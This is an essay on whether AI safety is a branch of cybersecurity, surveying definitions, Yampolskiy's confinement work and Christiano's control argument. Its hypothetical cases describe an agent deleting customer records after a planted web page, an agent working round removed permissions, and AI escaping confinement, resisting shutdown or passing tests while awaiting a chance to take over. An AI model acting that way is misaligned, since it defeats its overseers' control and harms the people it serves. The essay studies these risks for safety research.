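# Arguments that AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity

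## What safety, security and alignment mean, and three versions of the claim

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. Cybersecurity protects computers, data and the people who rely on them against anyone who tries to break in, steal or sabotage. The two fields developed largely separately, but since about 2010 some researchers and officials have argued that AI safety is, or should become, a branch of cybersecurity. The argument goes back to Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who coined the phrase "AI safety engineering". It had reached government by February 2025, when the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

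People who treat a dangerous AI system as a security problem look for an attacker and ask whether the defences would hold, while those who treat it as an engineering hazard look for faults and try to make them rarer. Neither approach obviously fits a system that has picked up an unwanted aim in training, and much of the argument is about such systems.

### Where the line runs

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguished safety from security mainly by the direction of harm. Safety work prevents a system from harming the world around it, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Security work protects the system from malicious outsiders, such as someone who slips corrupted examples into its training data.

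They also contrasted the threat models of the two kinds of work. A threat model describes who might attack, what they can do and what must be protected. Security researchers start from one, whereas safety researchers have more often assumed that nobody is attacking and have studied faults such as a badly specified objective or a situation the training data did not cover.

That assumption changes how engineers calculate risk. If a fault appears by accident once in a million uses, an engineer can estimate that rate from past data and decide whether it is tolerable. But an attacker who learns what triggers the fault can trigger it every time, so the estimate no longer predicts how often it will occur. If L(x) is the loss in situation x, the safety engineer tries to minimise the average of L(x) over situations drawn from a fixed distribution, while the security engineer tries to minimise the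 maximum of L(x) over every situation the attacker can bring about. The two fields therefore judge success differently. One working attack can discredit a security defence, while a safety measure that halves the number of accidents keeps its value even if a determined person could get round it.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) instead distinguishes safety from security by intent. In the paper, AI safety means that a system avoids unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security means resilience against intentional attacks that would expose secrets, alter data or behaviour, or make the service unavailable. Under this definition, a security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary who intends harm and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

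Their example is message transmission. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If noise garbles the text, the number no longer matches and Bob notices. But an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum. To detect this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The damage might be identical in both cases, but the checksum doesn't protect against the eavesdropper. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) has since adopted these intent-based definitions.

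The two schemes treat misuse differently. Qi and colleagues hold that it calls for both safety work, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and security work, which defends those refusals against jailbreaks (inputs that people design to get around them). Lin and colleagues divide misuse into safety and security cases. They class it under safety when a patient relies on wrong medical advice that a chatbot gave because of gaps in its training data, and under security when an attacker manipulates the chatbot into writing malicious code. This sense of "misuse" is unusually wide, since most writers reserve the word for deliberate acts.

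Some other borderline cases are easier. If a hacker takes over a car and crashes it, both papers call the hack a security failure and the crash a safety failure. Qi and colleagues add the reverse case, a jailbroken chatbot whose bomb-making instructions are too naive to be useful. The instructions pose little danger, but a security researcher would still count the broken guardrail as a failure. Intent can also be hard to judge, since some users give a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Both papers classify an AI system's escape from human control as a safety problem when no attacker is involved.

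Official documents have tended to use "safety" more broadly. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, from November 2023, AI safety covers harms "deliberate or accidental", while AI security means only protecting AI systems from attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the terms in much the same way. Yet when Peter Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, explained to a parliamentary committee why the institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute, he listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Those are mostly ways of using AI to attack people. In this wider sense, "AI security" means protecting both AI systems and people from anyone who deliberately attacks or misuses AI, so it includes harms that the 2023 definitions put under safety.

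Part of this dispute is about words, and arises only in languages that distinguish safety from security. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, Russian uses *bezopasnost*, and German uses *Sicherheit*, as the information systems scholar Sarah Spiekermann notes. When Chinese companies issued a set of voluntary AI commitments, the single word *anquan* in the title was translated as two words in the English version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. The Chinese site Secrss carries both versions. The difference between an accident and an attack, though, does not depend on the language. Qi and colleagues recall that American officials often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, which could expose weaknesses at home, and so had to explain the distinction to speakers of languages that do not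 mark it.

### Aims, rules and control

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users want. A system is misaligned when it pursues something else, with or without an outside attacker. This can happen because developers adjust a modern system until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and it may learn to pursue something they did not intend.

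Bengio and colleagues describe two ways alignment can fail. In goal misspecification, the system is trained on an imperfect measure of the real goal. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Alignment also depends on whose intentions count, since a system can do what its developer intends and still work against its users.

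A security policy just specifies what a system may and may not do, for example that only a manager may delete a customer's record. Security means upholding the policy against an adversary. An AI system can obey the policy fully and still be misaligned, because it can pursue the wrong aim by permitted means. A well-aligned system can also break the policy because somebody has deceived it.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues focus on the severe form, where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. They classify it as a malfunction, separate from malicious use, though they acknowledge that a person might deliberately direct a system to undermine control. Much of the literature closely links loss of control to misalignment without defining "control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) aims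 to define it, and says that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

### One deletion, three causes

Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools to act as well as write, access to its customer database. Four thousand customer records then disappear. Any of the following events would leave the database looking the same.

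**The planted page.** While looking something up online, the agent read a web page where an outsider had hidden an instruction to delete the records, and it deleted them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and nobody seriously disputes that it belongs to their field. All three of Lin and colleagues' elements are present: the page's author is the adversary, the records are the asset, and the vulnerability is the agent's failure to tell its owner's orders apart from other text it reads. The loss to the customers is still a safety matter in Qi and colleagues' terms.

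**The vague instruction.** A manager typed "clear out the old accounts", meaning closed ones, and the agent deleted the accounts of everyone who had joined before 2020. Lin and colleagues place misread instructions under safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), would call this a mistake, meaning harm that the system did not know it would cause. There is no adversary, and the paper recommends ordinary safety engineering: testing, staged release, and checking each action before it takes effect.

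**The learned aim.** In training, the developer rewarded the agent for keeping the number of unresolved complaints low. The agent learned to reduce that number, and deleting a customer's record reduces it by removing any open complaints from that customer. Nobody attacked the company, and the manager's instructions that morning were clear.

Lin and colleagues would class the learned aim as a safety problem, as they do misaligned objectives in general. Bengio and colleagues would call it a malfunction that began with a misspecified goal. Shah and colleagues would instead call the case misalignment, provided the agent knew that its developer did not intend the deletion. They summarise the driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary". They use "knew" very loosely, to cover a bias learned as a kind of instinct and harm that the system makes no attempt to hide. Their first line of defence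 is to train a system that lacks the bad aim. Their second, borrowed from computer security, is to treat the system as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be stealing, by limiting its access and monitoring it constantly.

The disagreement is about what counts as an adversary. Lin and colleagues include hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders among adversaries. If an AI agent can be a malicious insider, the learned aim is a security problem by their own definition. One can object that the agent has no malice towards the company and only does what a faulty scoring rule taught it, so the solution is to fix the rule and retrain the agent.

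But the two cases differ if the company responds by withdrawing the agent's permission to delete. If the cause was a vague instruction, this probably solves the problem, because the agent reports that it cannot finish the job. If the cause was a learned aim, the agent still has the aim that deletion served, and it may overwrite the records with blanks, merge them, or mark every complaint as a duplicate. To the company, this looks much like an intruder trying another way in, and the failure rate measured before the change is not a reliable guide to the rate after it. The security engineer's worst-case reasoning then seems to apply, whether or not the agent is malicious. How strongly it applies depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only call a delete function, and stops when the call fails, is closer to an ordinary mechanical fault than to an intruder.

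### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The **identity claim** is that AI safety problems and security problems are the same problems. It would gain support if cases like the learned aim could be fully described in terms of assets, adversaries and vulnerabilities, and if solutions to one kind of problem regularly solved the other. It would lose support if systems could withstand every attack and still do harm, as in Lin and colleagues' example of a medical AI system that is safe from data breaches but built on biased data. The vague instruction is also hard for the claim to cover, so a defender may prefer to limit the claim to misaligned systems and exclude plain mistakes.

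A subtler difficulty for the identity claim comes from *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), which discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI systems with general abilities. An aligned AGI does what people want, including people who want something terrible, and the paper argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. If reducing misalignment makes misuse more likely, it is hard to see how the two could be the same problem. A defender of the identity claim can reply that security already contains many such conflicts. For example, extra backups keep data available but also give a thief more copies to steal. The tension between misalignment and misuse therefore counts against the identity claim only if it is more fundamental than the tensions security engineers routinely manage.

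According to the weaker **method claim**, security's tools and habits are the best ones for AI safety, even if the problems differ. The central habit is the security mindset, which means asking how a system could be made to fail instead of why it should work. Useful evidence would show whether teams that assume a hostile system find failures that ordinary testing misses, whether access limits and monitoring contain a misaligned agent, and how much those controls reduce the agent's usefulness. Shah and colleagues accept part of the claim, since they treat misuse and misalignment as separate risks but still take much of their second line of defence from computer security.

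Qi and colleagues report that focusing on attackers can have drawbacks. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on an attacker's inputs, can improve its worst-case behaviour but make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A team preoccupied with determined attackers may also reject easy-to-implement measures that would have prevented accidents but that such attackers can bypass. Safety work can also neglect security. In one 2023 technical report on a language model, Qi and colleagues counted 299 occurrences of "safety" and five of "security", none of the five about attacks on AI.

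The **institutional claim** is that security bodies and security law should lead on AI risk. Someone could hold it while rejecting the other two claims, simply because security agencies have the clearances, the budgets and the attention of ministers. Kyle's letter, which stresses "serious AI risks with security implications", is an example. Evidence would favour the claim if security bodies gained access and powers that safety bodies had lacked and used them on misaligned systems as well as on criminals, and would count against it if risks without an attacker stopped getting attention.

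A mandate written for security could leave out accidents, much as safety rules for medical devices once left out cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for the safety of these devices, yet had to issue guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on the point in 2022. Secrecy is another possible drawback. In *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), a study of hazardous industries such as aviation and oil, Bieder and Pettersen Gould observe that security research may require confidentiality about its results, whereas safety research and practice aim for as much openness as possible.

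## 2010 to 2018: AI safety engineering and the comparison with cybersecurity

Roman Yampolskiy first made the case for AI safety engineering at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011. His paper, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, argued with philosophers and attacked machine ethics, the study of how machines might make moral decisions. He thought it misguided to let machines make such decisions or to give them rights. He called instead for a new science whose challenge would be to build systems that can prove they are safe even under recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable.

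Yampolskiy came to AI safety from computer security. In an interview with Lucas Perry for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds* (2018), he said that his doctoral research was about telling people and bots apart by their behaviour. Online poker rooms were full of bots at the time, and he had run a few himself. He then began to ask whether anyone could still enforce security on much more capable programs. But the goal he set for the new science concerned what a machine values, and he treated security mainly as a temporary measure.

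### Values first, confinement as a stopgap

In 2012 Yampolskiy and Fox expanded the conference paper into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* and explained why they thought machine ethics had made no real progress. Most papers in the field debated which existing school of ethics to build into machines, whether Kantian, utilitarian or religious, but those schools had developed to serve human societies. They argued that no single code would satisfy everyone, because moral norms differ between cultures and individuals, and human values are inconsistent. The field also concentrated on machines of roughly human intelligence or below.

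That second complaint matters because ordinary social pressures might restrain a human-level machine. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people need not care much what robots want, as long as they obey the law and respect property. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that this works only while the robots have something to gain from cooperating or to fear from punishment. A system far more powerful than the state could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything people might offer for good behaviour.

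They also distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because no list of rules covers every situation, and a system cleverer than the people who wrote the list could find the gaps. Testing a machine's moral knowledge would not help either, because a machine can correctly predict how people answer moral questions without being motivated to act well.

They asked for systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement". The safety mechanism would have to keep working through thousands of generations of redesign without human help. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof, which outsiders could check, that both it and its planned successor were safe. They did not think an external constraint could do this, and wrote that "the AI must want to cooperate".

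They admitted that the mathematics was daunting. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that its own reasoning is sound, so an AI system might be unable to prove that a successor which reasons as it does is safe. A single bug could also invalidate a proof of safety. But they expected the AI itself to help. It would have a reason to protect its goal, because changing the goal would make the original one less likely to be achieved. They borrowed an illustration from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die.

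This programme probably does not avoid the disputes of machine ethics, because someone still has to decide which values count as human-friendly. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a goal system that took account of all human values at once, which is almost as contentious as choosing between Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. Perry similarly objected in the Future of Life Institute interview that even a perfectly obedient system would carry out the ethics of whoever gave it orders. Yampolskiy answered that he had no solution and was only pointing out problems with each approach.

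The programme is also a weak basis for the claim that AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity. The founders of AI safety engineering mainly wanted to get the choice of good values right, and that choice is much harder to describe in terms of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability than a theft of customer records is.

Yampolskiy and Fox linked AI safety to computer security by presenting the confinement of an AI system as a security challenge. The task is to keep the system in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside world unless the people in charge authorise it. This applies to legitimate channels and to covert ones, which are routes that nobody intended for communication. Security researchers had long worked on the same problem for ordinary software.

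One form of confinement restricts operators to questions that have a few predefined answers, which a person could check without the system's help. For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which will take three years to test, could ask the system which to try first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by at most three years, and such a short answer leaves little room for a hidden message. Asking the system for so little makes it safer but also limits what anyone can gain from it.

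Yampolskiy and Fox called every such arrangement a stopgap, since a system more intelligent than its guards might outwit them. Yampolskiy still held this view in 2018. He compared confinement to the isolated computers researchers use to study viruses, and thought it was useful for experiments on a system that was still learning but would eventually fail to contain a more intelligent one.

They also looked outside security for institutions, proposing review boards like those that oversee medical research. Experts on these boards would judge whether a project might lead to AGI and could recommend anything from supervision to a ban. The 2012 case for AI safety engineering therefore included a modest version of the method claim but nothing resembling the institutional claim.

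### One research area among four

A much larger group of researchers soon gave security a definite but limited place. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda first released in January 2015, listed it as one of four areas of computer science that could make AI systems behave as intended. The agenda accompanied an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. Its four areas correspond to different ways in which a system can fail:

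- **Verification** asks how to prove that a system satisfies its formal requirements, or "Did I build the system right?"
- **Validity** asks whether a system that meets those requirements might still behave in unwanted ways, or "Did I build the right system?"
- **Security** is about preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised people.
- **Control** asks whether people can still correct a system after it starts operating, or "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

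The agent that deleted four thousand customer records illustrates the scheme. If it obeyed an instruction an outsider had hidden on a web page, the failure is one of security. If it learned in training to reduce complaints by deleting customers, the failure is one of validity. If the company then tried to correct the agent and it evaded the correction, that would be a failure of control.

Russell and colleagues explained the gap between verification and validity by noting that a proof about an AI system typically has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ", where φ stands for the designer's assumptions and ψ for the requirements. Even if the proof is correct, the system can be harmful because φ is false in the real world or because ψ poorly describes what people wanted. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible.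 If it can empty its container, it can satisfy the requirement by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

Nobody has attacked the vacuum cleaner, so a stronger defence against attackers would not help. Security can help enforce the requirement ψ against an adversary, but it cannot establish that ψ is the right requirement. Engineers cannot simply prove this either, because no separate formal definition of "beneficial" exists to check ψ against. Computer scientists had by then mathematically checked an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, against a formal specification, which gives strong protection against crashes and unsafe operations. But Russell and colleagues noted that this protection is only as strong as the assumptions behind the specification.

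The division is less clear in the agenda's long-term section. Russell and colleagues thought it might be useful to build "containers" for AI systems if researchers failed to solve validity and control, and they cited Yampolskiy's work on confinement. They expected computer security to benefit from having to defend against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outsiders. A badly built AI system thus becomes a security problem when the other defences have failed, which is much the same order of priority as in Yampolskiy and Fox's paper.

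They classed some resistance by AI systems as a problem of control rather than security. A system that is trying to complete a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including being switched off. To address this, they favoured designing "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction. Ten years later, researchers still treated security as one concern among several. Respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025) chose from a list of research categories that included both "hardware and infrastructure security for AI" and subjects such as provable safety.

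### The malevolent designer

Yampolskiy made a bolder claim in November 2015, when he called AI safety research "a significant sub-field of cybersecurity" near the beginning of *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015). The paper's table sorts dangerous systems into eight cells, according to the cause of the danger and whether it arose before or after deployment. The four possible causes are someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings and changes the system made to itself.

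The phrase appears in a reply to sceptics, who argued that the feared side effects would depend on how engineers built future systems and might never appear. Yampolskiy answered that this objection does not apply to systems that people deliberately build to be dangerous, so it cannot undermine the importance of AI safety research. The reply supports the sub-field claim only for deliberate acts. His other categories include a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory and a user giving a badly thought-out command, and he offered no argument that those belong to cybersecurity.

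He did argue that AI "made malevolent on purpose" is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. Someone who sets out to build a harmful system can include every fault that might arise by accident and then add more, so the worst system anyone could build on purpose must be at least as bad as the worst anyone could build by mistake.

This argument is sound as a statement about the maximum possible harm, which is what security engineers usually care about. But it does not show how likely such a system is, and Yampolskiy also called intentional malevolence the most important problem in AI safety. To support that, he would need to show that deliberate attempts are common and successful enough to outweigh the mistakes of the far larger number of people who mean no harm.

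His other writings also make the gap between malice and accident look small. Yampolskiy and Fox had argued that a superintelligent system without human-friendly goals would probably cause human extinction as a side effect, by using up resources that people need. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) likewise thought that a system merely neutral towards human needs could do great harm. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, published in The Conversation in June 2016, Yampolskiy ranked what a malevolent system might do from bad to worse, with enslavement and torture near the end and the extermination of humanity last. If an indifferent system could also cause human extinction, malice cannot make the worst case on that list much worse.

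A malicious designer also has to align a system with their own wishes before it can reliably carry out a harmful plan, while a careless designer can cause a disaster without solving that problem. Because this kind of misuse depends on alignment, better alignment techniques could make it easier, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry.

The argument holds up better when it concerns defence, because an attacker can study a safety mechanism and aim at its weakest point, which an accident does not do. Yampolskiy gave the example of a system whose goal is to reduce the number of cancer cases. If a hacker reverses one sign in the formula that scores its performance, the system will try to increase them. A safety mechanism that malevolent people can disable is therefore inadequate, however well it works in ordinary use, and alignment needs security to last. Alignment and security are still different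 tasks, because someone has to specify the right goal before security can protect it.

Pistono and Yampolskiy also wanted AI safety researchers to follow security researchers in publishing attacks as well as defences, so that defenders learn what to expect. Hundreds of papers had proposed ways to make AI safe, but they knew of none about how someone might design a malevolent system. They listed people who might try, including militaries, governments, criminals, doomsday cults and unethical safety researchers who wanted to justify their funding. They also described conditions that would favour such a project, such as secrecy and a lack of expert oversight.

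Yet they withheld details that would help a wrongdoer if those details were not already obvious and the flaw could not be fixed quickly. That exception shows a weakness in the analogy. Publishing a software flaw usually makes sense because the maker can repair it and send the repair to users. If nobody knows how to repair the flaw, publication may help attackers much more than defenders. The two authors found the same difficulty with open-source code, which lets more people find faults but also lets more people make a safe product dangerous. They said it was unclear how to solve this.

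Research on machine ethics continued after Yampolskiy's criticism and took up some of his concerns. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a paper about designing AI systems that behave ethically, includes a section on dangerous and deliberately unethical AI. The section cites his work and discusses how AI systems can protect themselves from abuse.

### From a list of accidents to a law of security

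The fullest comparison of the two fields is *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, October 2016). The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke about the word processor, but the argument is serious. It starts with a timeline of sixteen AI failures.

The timeline begins in 1959 with the General Problem Solver, a program that could not solve real-world problems, and ends in 2016 with failures that include a fatal crash of a self-driving car. It also includes a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983 and image-tagging software that labelled black people as gorillas in 2015. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker counted only failures that involved the intelligence the system was meant to display, and only the first case of each kind. They excluded failures due to hacking or any other intentional cause.

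They saw an exponential trend in the list, and ten of the sixteen entries date from 2015 and 2016. But Yampolskiy thanked his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples, and people tend to remember recent news when asked for examples. The list also doesn't account for how many AI systems were in use each year. The threshold for failure was low too, since one entry is a Go program losing a single game in a match it won. The timeline shows that AI systems fail in many ways, but it is weak evidence that they were becoming more likely to fail.

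The exclusion of hacking matters more for the argument, because it leaves a record of what Lin and colleagues would class as safety failures, which cannot be used to measure how often attacks on AI systems succeed. The exclusion was also hard to apply. One entry is a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter, a reference to Microsoft's Tay, which the company withdrew sixteen hours after its launch in March 2016. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* discusses Tay in its section on abuse, which also describes how people can lead a learning system to bad conclusions with carefully chosen inputs.

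Yampolskiy and Spellchecker drew a general rule from the timeline: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They predicted, for instance, that joke-writing software would sometimes not be funny and that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways human doctors would not. An AGI, which could do everything specialised systems do, could fail in all the ways they do, and in new ways when those failures combine.

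They then stated a parallel rule, the Fundamental Theorem of Security: "Every security system will eventually fail." They supported it with examples of picked locks, prison escapes, counterfeit money, hijacked aircraft and hacked computers. They were generalising from history and gave no proof. They added that if a security system has not failed yet, one should "just wait longer", so no observation could count against the rule. The weaker claim that the chance of failure never reaches zero is easier to accept.

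Yampolskiy and Spellchecker next borrowed the idea of reduction from theoretical computer science, where problem A reduces to problem B if any solution to B would also give a solution to A. They proposed that making an AGI safe reduces to making a particular human safe, which they called the Safe Human Problem. Both require controlling an agent that has at least human intelligence and can affect its surroundings. They then pointed out that thousands of years of law, religion, education, punishment and love have not made people safe. People still kill, lie and steal, usually in proportion to how much they can get away with.

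As stated, the reduction runs in the wrong direction to support this pessimistic conclusion. If AGI safety reduces to human safety, then making humans safe would solve the AGI problem. Failing to make humans safe would prove nothing about AGI, because AGI safety might have an easier solution. Showing that AGI safety is at least as hard would require the opposite reduction, in which any method that makes an AGI safe would also work on a person. That seems doubtful, since engineers can copy, inspect and rewrite a program in ways that are impossible with a human being. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker conceded that changing an AI's source code is easier in practice than changing a person's DNA.

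The comparison works better as an analogy. People have human values, yet others can bribe or deceive them, and they often put their own interests above the interests they are supposed to serve. Teaching a machine human values might therefore not be enough to make it safe. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concluded that AI safety is "at least partially, an adversarial field", like cryptography or security.

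This was a considerable change from 2012, when Yampolskiy and Fox had made human-friendly values the main goal and expected an AI system to defend its own goals, as Gandhi would. The 2016 paper suggested instead that a superintelligent system might come to see its friendliness towards humans as an irrational bias and remove it, much as some people raised with a duty to serve God later lose their faith. There is little evidence for either prediction, since one is based on a thought experiment and the other on an analogy with religious doubt, but which one is right affects how much security has to do. If a system protects good values once it has them, security mainly has to stop outsiders from tampering with them, whereas if it may discard them at any time, its owners have to treat it as a possible insider threat for as long as it runs.

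### Fewer breaches or none

Despite these parallels, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thought the two fields had different goals. Cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety must ensure that "zero attacks succeed in bypassing the safety mechanisms". When ordinary security fails, someone may lose money or privacy, or occasionally a life, and the defenders can try again. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker considered failures of today's specialised AI systems to be equally serious. But a single failure of a superintelligent system might cause an irrecoverable catastrophe, so its designers would have only one chance.

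A little arithmetic shows how demanding this standard is. Let p be the chance that any one attempt to get past the safety mechanism succeeds, and let n be the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.001, so the mechanism stops an average of 999 out of every 1,000 attempts. Many security teams would be happy with that. Over 1,000 attempts, however, the chance of having no failures is only about 37%. To raise that chance to about 99%, the designers would have to reduce p by a factor of 100, to 0.00001. If the number of attempts then rose from 1,000 to 100,000, the chance would fall back to about 37%.

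If every attempt has the same nonzero chance p of succeeding, the chance of avoiding failure approaches zero as attempts accumulate. This is the strongest argument for the claim that every security system eventually fails. The claim is weaker if defenders learn from each attempt. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and repairs halve that chance after each attempt. The chances then add up to no more than 2%, so the probability of never failing stays at 98% or more, however many attempts follow. Few defenders could improve that quickly, but the example shows that an imperfect system need not eventually fail.

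The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which real attacks rarely are. For example, a mechanism might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fatal flaw, where every attempt succeeds if the flaw exists and none succeeds if it does not. Any single attempt still has a 0.001 chance of success, but repeating it adds no risk, so the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is 99.9% instead of 37%.

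An adversary that learns from its failures has the opposite effect. Suppose its chance of success is 0.001% on the first attempt and rises by 0.001 percentage points with each further attempt, reaching 1% on the thousandth. The chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is then less than 1%, although the mechanism looked excellent at the start. A capable AI system that could remember what it had tried would be more like this adversary than like a random fault.

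Independence matters just as much when a defence has several layers. If each of three layers misses one attempt in 100 and their failures are unrelated, only one attempt in a million gets through all three. If the same trick defeats every layer, one attempt in 100 gets through, as many as with a single layer. How well layered safeguards confine an AI system therefore depends largely on whether a system that can fool one of them can probably fool the others.

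The assumption that designers get only one chance is harder to test. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treated the outcome as binary, with people either having a safe and controlled superintelligence or not. But a breach can fall short of disaster if people notice it and respond in time. If the chance of a breach is p in each of n trials, and the chance that a breach is irrecoverable is q, then the chance of avoiding disaster is (1 − pq)ⁿ. With p at 0.001, n at 1,000 and q at 0.01, it is about 99%, the same as if the mechanism were a hundred times less likely to fail and every breach were irrecoverable. Much ordinary security work aims to lower q, for example by detecting intruders early and keeping backups.

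People may also learn from systems that are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker accepted that a human could play the part of the AI in tests of systems up to human level, and investigators were able to study the 2026 breaches in which AI agents broke into outside companies' computers. It is unclear how far such lessons apply to much more capable systems. Drawing on Bostrom, Yampolskiy warned in 2015 that an AI system might behave well for years and pass every test while it waited for an opportunity to take over. If so, good behavior by weaker systems would be little evidence that the first system capable of taking over would also behave well.

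The one-chance assumption therefore seems reasonable for a system that can do irreversible harm before anyone reacts, but wrong for most less capable systems. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker described distinguishing projects that could lead to AGI from those that could not as an open problem of fundamental importance.

In the formula, better confinement lowers p, and better values, the aim that Yampolskiy and Fox put first, lower n, because a system that wants to cooperate has little reason to try to get past its safeguards. Cutting the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10, with p still at 0.001, again gives about a 99% chance of no failure. Outsiders would still attack such a system, so n would not fall to zero. But a security team usually can't control how many attackers it faces, whereas the people who train an AI system have some influence over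 whether the system becomes an attacker.

### How far Yampolskiy took the comparison

Yampolskiy continued to describe the relationship between the fields in different ways. He had called AI safety a sub-field of cybersecurity in 2015, but in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018) he set out to explain how the two differ. In the Future of Life Institute interview that year, he said that "everything we learned in security is now applicable" to intelligent systems, but also that AI safety was very different from standard cybersecurity, in which a person whose credit card has been stolen simply gets a new one. He dismissed "alignment" as new words for wanting a safe and secure system that does what its designers intended.

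On the most consistent reading, he held a strong version of the method claim, in which security's tools apply to AI but its tolerance of occasional failure does not. He did not go as far as the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who was making the identity claim in the same period, that control problems are themselves security problems.

Even this reading exaggerates the difference between the fields. Yampolskiy himself says that failures of specialised AI systems are about as serious as ordinary security failures, so the demand for zero failures applies to only part of AI safety. Some security failures are also permanent, since nobody can make a secret private again once it has been published. The two standards differ because people can recover from some failures and not others, which is true in both fields.

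Yampolskiy's claim about tools had less support than his confidence suggested. He and Spellchecker reported no experiment in which security techniques made an AI system safer than other methods did, and they also looked for useful techniques in software engineering and software verification. They warned that some familiar practices would not transfer. Software companies often have volunteers test nearly finished products and report faults, but testing a superintelligence this way would be reckless. Lin and colleagues later argued that safety and security rely on distinct methods, nearly the opposite of Yampolskiy's view.

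Yampolskiy also did not expect the borrowed tools to be enough. The 2016 paper concluded that designers could at best produce a "probabilistically safe" system. It rejected a ban on AGI as impractical and suggested that people could get most of the benefits of AI from specialised systems. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) later argued that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. If he is right, anyone who builds an AGI can only try to make failures rarer and less damaging, which is how the 2016 paper described the work of cybersecurity.

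## From 2016: the claim that control problems are security problems

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a short post called *Control and security* that the set of security problems and the set of control problems were "basically the same". He had once thought the two subjects were largely unrelated, but a researcher at OpenAI had played a large part in changing his mind.

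Christiano used "control" to mean something close to alignment. *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (Christiano, 2016) treats the three terms as increasingly specific and uses "control" to mean that AI systems attempt to do the right thing and don't pursue the wrong one. Russell and colleagues had used the word more narrowly, for correcting a system that is already running, and many researchers now use "AI control" for measures that contain a system they do not trust. In Christiano's sense, the agent that deleted customer records because it had learned in training to keep complaints down is a control problem even before anyone tries to correct or contain it.

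He also thought researchers should describe control problems in security terms, because security problems sound less exotic. He denied that this was a trick, because he expected the technical difficulties to appear first in security settings.

### An argument from attackers

The post is brief, but one can reconstruct the argument from it and from Christiano's replies to readers:

1. An AI system has a control problem if there are situations in which it pursues something its designers did not want.
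2. If the problem is serious, some input or set of circumstances will lead the system to do serious harm.
3. Some people would gain from that harm, and they will search for such inputs and construct them on purpose.
4. A deliberate search usually finds a rare input long before chance produces it.
5. A serious control problem will therefore usually appear first as a weakness that an attacker exploits, and a system that can withstand every attack has no serious control problem left.

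The fourth step is the strongest, since it is the ordinary reason for treating attacks differently from accidents. The fifth is much more ambitious because it assumes that attackers can bring about every situation in which the system would do harm, including those that depend on what the system knows or how much power it has.

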